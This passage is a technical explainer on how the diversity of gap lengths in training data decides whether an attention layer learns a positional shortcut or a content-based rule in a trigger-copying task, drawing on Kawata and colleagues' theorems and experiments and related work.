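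With two possible triggers in training, the scores on the test sequence with gaps 1 and 5 depend on the training gaps. If every training gap was 3, the wrong position (5) scores $1/9 \approx 0.11$ and the right position (3) scores $1/18 \approx 0.06$. If the training gaps were uniform between 3 and 8, position 5 scores 0.019 and position 3 scores 0.038. The large step size multiplies these differences, so softmax puts nearly all the attention on the wrong tokens in the first case and on the right token in the second.

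Kawata and colleagues trained a layer with 16 tokens in both settings and plotted the attention matrix. When the gap was always 3, the matrix had a strong link from position 9 to position 5 and a weaker content rule. When the gap ranged from 3 to 8, it had many weak positional links, and the content rule dominated.

### The max-sum ratio

Kawata and colleagues measure the diversity of the gap lengths with the max-sum ratio,

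$$R = \frac{\max_\ell\, q_\ell/\ell}{\sum_\ell q_\ell/\ell} .$$

The numerator of $R$ is the strength of the strongest positional link, and the denominator is the strength of the content rule before it is split between triggers. The definition uses $\ell$ instead of $2\ell+3$, which changes the ratio by at most a constant factor. In the simplified picture, the strongest positional score is about $N_{\text{trg}}R$ times the content score, so the content rule should outweigh the positional link if $R$ is below about $1/N_{\text{trg}}$.

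For uniform gap lengths, the probabilities cancel. With lengths 10 to 29, for example,

$$R = \frac{1/10}{1/10 + 1/11 + \dots + 1/29} = \frac{0.1}{1.133} \approx 0.088 .$$

| Gap lengths in training | $R$ | $N_{\text{trg}}R$ for 5 triggers | $N_{\text{trg}}R$ for 15 triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One length | 1 | 5 | 15 |
| 1 to 20 | 0.278 | 1.4 | 4.2 |
| 10 to 29 | 0.088 | 0.44 | 1.3 |
| 100 to 119 | 0.055 | 0.27 | 0.82 |

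The last three rows all have 20 equally likely lengths, but their ratios differ by a factor of five. When the lengths run from 1 to 20, the shortest gap supplies 28 per cent of the total signal. All lengths contribute nearly equally when they run from 100 to 119, and the ratio is close to its minimum of $1/20$.

Adding longer gaps to a range that includes very short ones is therefore inefficient. With ten triggers and a threshold of exactly $1/10$, a uniform range starting at 1 would have to extend to 12,367, while one starting at 10 would only have to extend to 26.

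Longer sequences also take more computation. If computation grows with the square of the gap length, the distribution that reaches $R = 1/N_{\text{trg}}$ with the least computation gives each length up to $N_{\text{trg}}$ a probability proportional to that length. For ten triggers, the average squared gap is then 55, compared with 348 for the uniform range from 10 to 26. Kawata and colleagues note that the best distribution may differ if the number of examples is also counted.

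### The same transition with infinite and finite data

The infinite-data theorem covers the two-step procedure with exact population gradients. It gives two thresholds, $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$, both of order $1/N_{\text{trg}}$. If $R < \epsilon_1$, the layer generalizes to all pairs of gaps. If $R > \epsilon_2$, it fails on some sequences with unequal gaps.

The proof constructs such a sequence. It has the length at which the positional link is strongest, its first trigger is away from the usual place, and all its irrelevant tokens are copies of one token $u$. The layer attends to the middle of the sequence, which contains only $u$, so it predicts $u$.

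The theorem is more informative about how the threshold scales than about where it lies. The proof's constants guarantee success with one trigger only when the ratio is about 0.03 or less, and failure with a single gap length only when there are at least 42 triggers. The simplified scores suggest that the actual transition is much closer to $1/N_{\text{trg}}$.

The finite-sample theorem reaches the same conclusion, again with thresholds of order $1/N_{\text{trg}}$. It uses $M_V$ sequences for the step on $V$ and $M_{KQ}$ new ones for the step on $W$. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the theorem requires

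$$M_{KQ} \gtrsim \frac{N^3}{N_{\text{trg}}^2}\Big(\sum_\ell\sqrt{q_\ell}\Big)^2, \qquad M_V \gtrsim \frac{N^5}{N_{\text{trg}}^2}\left(\frac{\sum_\ell\sqrt{q_\ell}}{\sum_\ell q_\ell/\ell}\right)^2 .$$

For $K$ equally likely gap lengths, $\big(\sum_\ell\sqrt{q_\ell}\big)^2$ equals $K$, so a more diverse distribution also needs more sequences. With 16 tokens, two triggers and gaps from 3 to 8, the formulas give about 6,100 sequences for $W$ and 38 million for $V$. Kawata and colleagues used 8,192 sequences in their experiment with these settings, so the bound for $V$ is probably very loose.

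These requirements determine how many sequences the theorem requires to guarantee the population outcome, whether that is success or failure. The ratio $R$ depends on the distribution of gap lengths, not the number of sequences, so when $R$ is above the upper threshold, a larger sample makes failure more certain.

A very small sample can make the shortcut stronger than it is under the population gradient. Among 20 sequences with gaps drawn uniformly from 100 to 119, some length will typically occur three times, so the sample ratio is about 0.15 instead of 0.055. More sequences would lower the ratio, but only to its population value.

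### Experiments with two steps and with ordinary training

In the main two-step experiments, Kawata and colleagues drew gap lengths uniformly between a minimum and a maximum, both between 3 and 15. They tested each layer on 1,024 sequences with unequal gaps. Accuracy tended to rise with the maximum gap length, and a wider range was needed when there were more triggers, as the theory predicts. They used a step size of 1,000 for $V$, whereas the theorems require it to be of order 1.

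When the layer returned a wrong token, a common error was the token at position $(T+1)/2$, where the output token would be if the gaps were equal. Another was the token at the leftmost position that held an output token in training, regardless of the test sequence's length. This second error fits the mixed entry that links the trigger directly to a position, because short gaps make that link strongest. Both errors became rarer as the range of gaps widened.

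Another experiment used a three-layer transformer with separate key and query matrices and a feedforward network in each layer. All parameters were trained together with AdamW, a variant of Adam with weight decay, on 32,768 sequences with 32 tokens and one trigger. The embeddings contained no information about the previous token, so the model had to learn to find that token. Again, accuracy on unequal gaps rose and positional errors fell as the training gaps became more diverse, but the transition was less sharp.

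This is good evidence that diversity affects which rule a model learns under ordinary training. It is weaker evidence that more data would not help, because the training set was the same size throughout. Training also stopped once accuracy on fresh sequences with equal gaps exceeded 90 per cent, so some models' rules might have changed with more training.

### Which errors more examples remove

If two rules make the same predictions on every possible training sequence, they have the same loss on every sample, however large. So the starting weights, the architecture and the path of training determine which rule the layer learns. In the trigger task, the layer learns the rule with the stronger early gradient.

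The situation changes if the positional rule fits the training distribution only approximately. In *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model*, Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024) analyse an attention layer whose target depends partly on content and partly on position. They calculate which weights minimize the empirical loss as the number of examples $n$ and the token dimension $d$ grow together. These weights are positional when $n/d$ is small and respond to content once $n/d$ exceeds a critical value.

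More examples from the same distribution therefore do remove the positional solution in this model, probably because the layer has to estimate a direction in $d$ dimensions to use content, which helps only with enough data. However, Cui and colleagues' result concerns the global minimum of the empirical loss, which training may not reach. Arnaboldi and colleagues found that one-pass SGD can end at a positional minimum even when the content-based minimum is lower.

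| Error | Population loss | Effect of more examples from the same distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Memorization through noise tokens | Higher than that of the right rule | Usually removes it |
| Positional rule that fits approximately | Higher than that of the content rule | Can remove it, if training finds the better minimum |
| Positional rule that fits exactly | Equal to that of the content rule | None, once the sample reflects the distribution |

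Changing the distribution can help even in the last case. One option is to include sequences with unequal gaps, where the positional rule is wrong. Another is to keep the gaps equal within each sequence but vary their length between sequences, which leaves the positional rule perfectly accurate but weakens its gradient. The theorem on trigger copying concerns this second option.

If unequal gaps are possible but very rare, a small sample may contain none. Suppose one sequence in 10,000 has them. A sample of 1,000 then has a 90 per cent chance of containing none, while a sample of 100,000 contains about ten. Those few sequences give the positional rule a higher loss than the content rule, but they would hardly change a single early gradient step, because the other 99.99 per cent fit both rules.

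The kind of training data also matters in a task without triggers. Ye, Fu and colleagues, in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, train a simplified transformer to decide whether two points in a graph are connected. With $L$ layers, the model can solve the task for graphs of diameter up to $3^L$, which is 27 for three layers. They prove that whether the model learns the general algorithm depends on whether most training graphs are within this limit.

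### A test for telling shortcuts from memorization

Geirhos and colleagues distinguish overfitting from shortcuts by where each fails. Attention can be tested the same way, by measuring accuracy first on fresh sequences with the training layout and then on fresh sequences with a different layout.

| Fresh data, same layout | Fresh data, changed layout | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | Memorization or an unfinished rule |
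| Succeeds | Fails | Positional shortcut |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | A rule that works for the tested layouts |

Accuracy on the training set separates the two explanations in the top row, because an unfinished layer usually does poorly there too.

The test should change the layout but keep the length fixed, because even a layer that has learned the right rule can fail on longer sequences if its score lead is too small. Kawata and colleagues do this by moving the first trigger and keeping the total number of irrelevant tokens fixed. If the training gaps are both 10, a test sequence could have gaps of 4 and 16. The last trigger is still at position 23, but the output token moves from position 12 to 6. A layer that returns the token at position 12 is probably using the positional rule, although with a vocabulary of 32 tokens, that token is also the right answer in about 3 per cent of sequences.

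The trigger should also move far enough that the output token leaves the positions favoured by the positional part of the attention matrix. That part favours two neighbouring positions, 12 and 13 in this example. If the first gap grows from 10 to 11, the output token is at position 13 and still gets positional attention. The proof avoids this by requiring the failing sequence's first gap to be outside the range 9 to 12.

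The test detects only errors that affect predictions on fresh data. A layer that overfits benignly, as in Sakamoto and Sato's work, can therefore pass both parts.

### What the proof leaves out

Both theorems analyze one early gradient step per matrix, so it is unclear whether longer training would correct the shortcut. On sequences with equal gaps, both rules select the same token, so once attention saturates, the loss is small and provides little signal for replacing one rule with the other. In the three-layer model, weight decay and the other layers could still change how much the model relies on each rule.

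The embedding also gives the layer the identity of the previous token. With ordinary embeddings, a transformer typically needs an earlier layer that attends to the previous token, and the content rule can form only after that layer begins to work. The positional rule does not depend on that layer, so it may have a larger advantage in such a model. The three-layer experiment shows that diverse gaps can still overcome this advantage, but the theorem does not determine how diverse they must be to do so. Kawata and colleagues leave the joint training of two layers to future work.

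The theorems also assume absolute positions, with a separate vector for each position. Many language models instead use relative encodings, which represent the distance between two tokens. In the trigger task, the output token is $\ell+1$ positions before the last trigger, so a rule that uses one fixed distance works only if all gaps have the same length. With varied gaps, this rule would fail on the training distribution, so more examples could reveal the failure. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) reports that relative encodings generalize on a simple induction task, while other encodings do better on some other tasks. Which positional shortcuts can arise with relative encodings is an open question.
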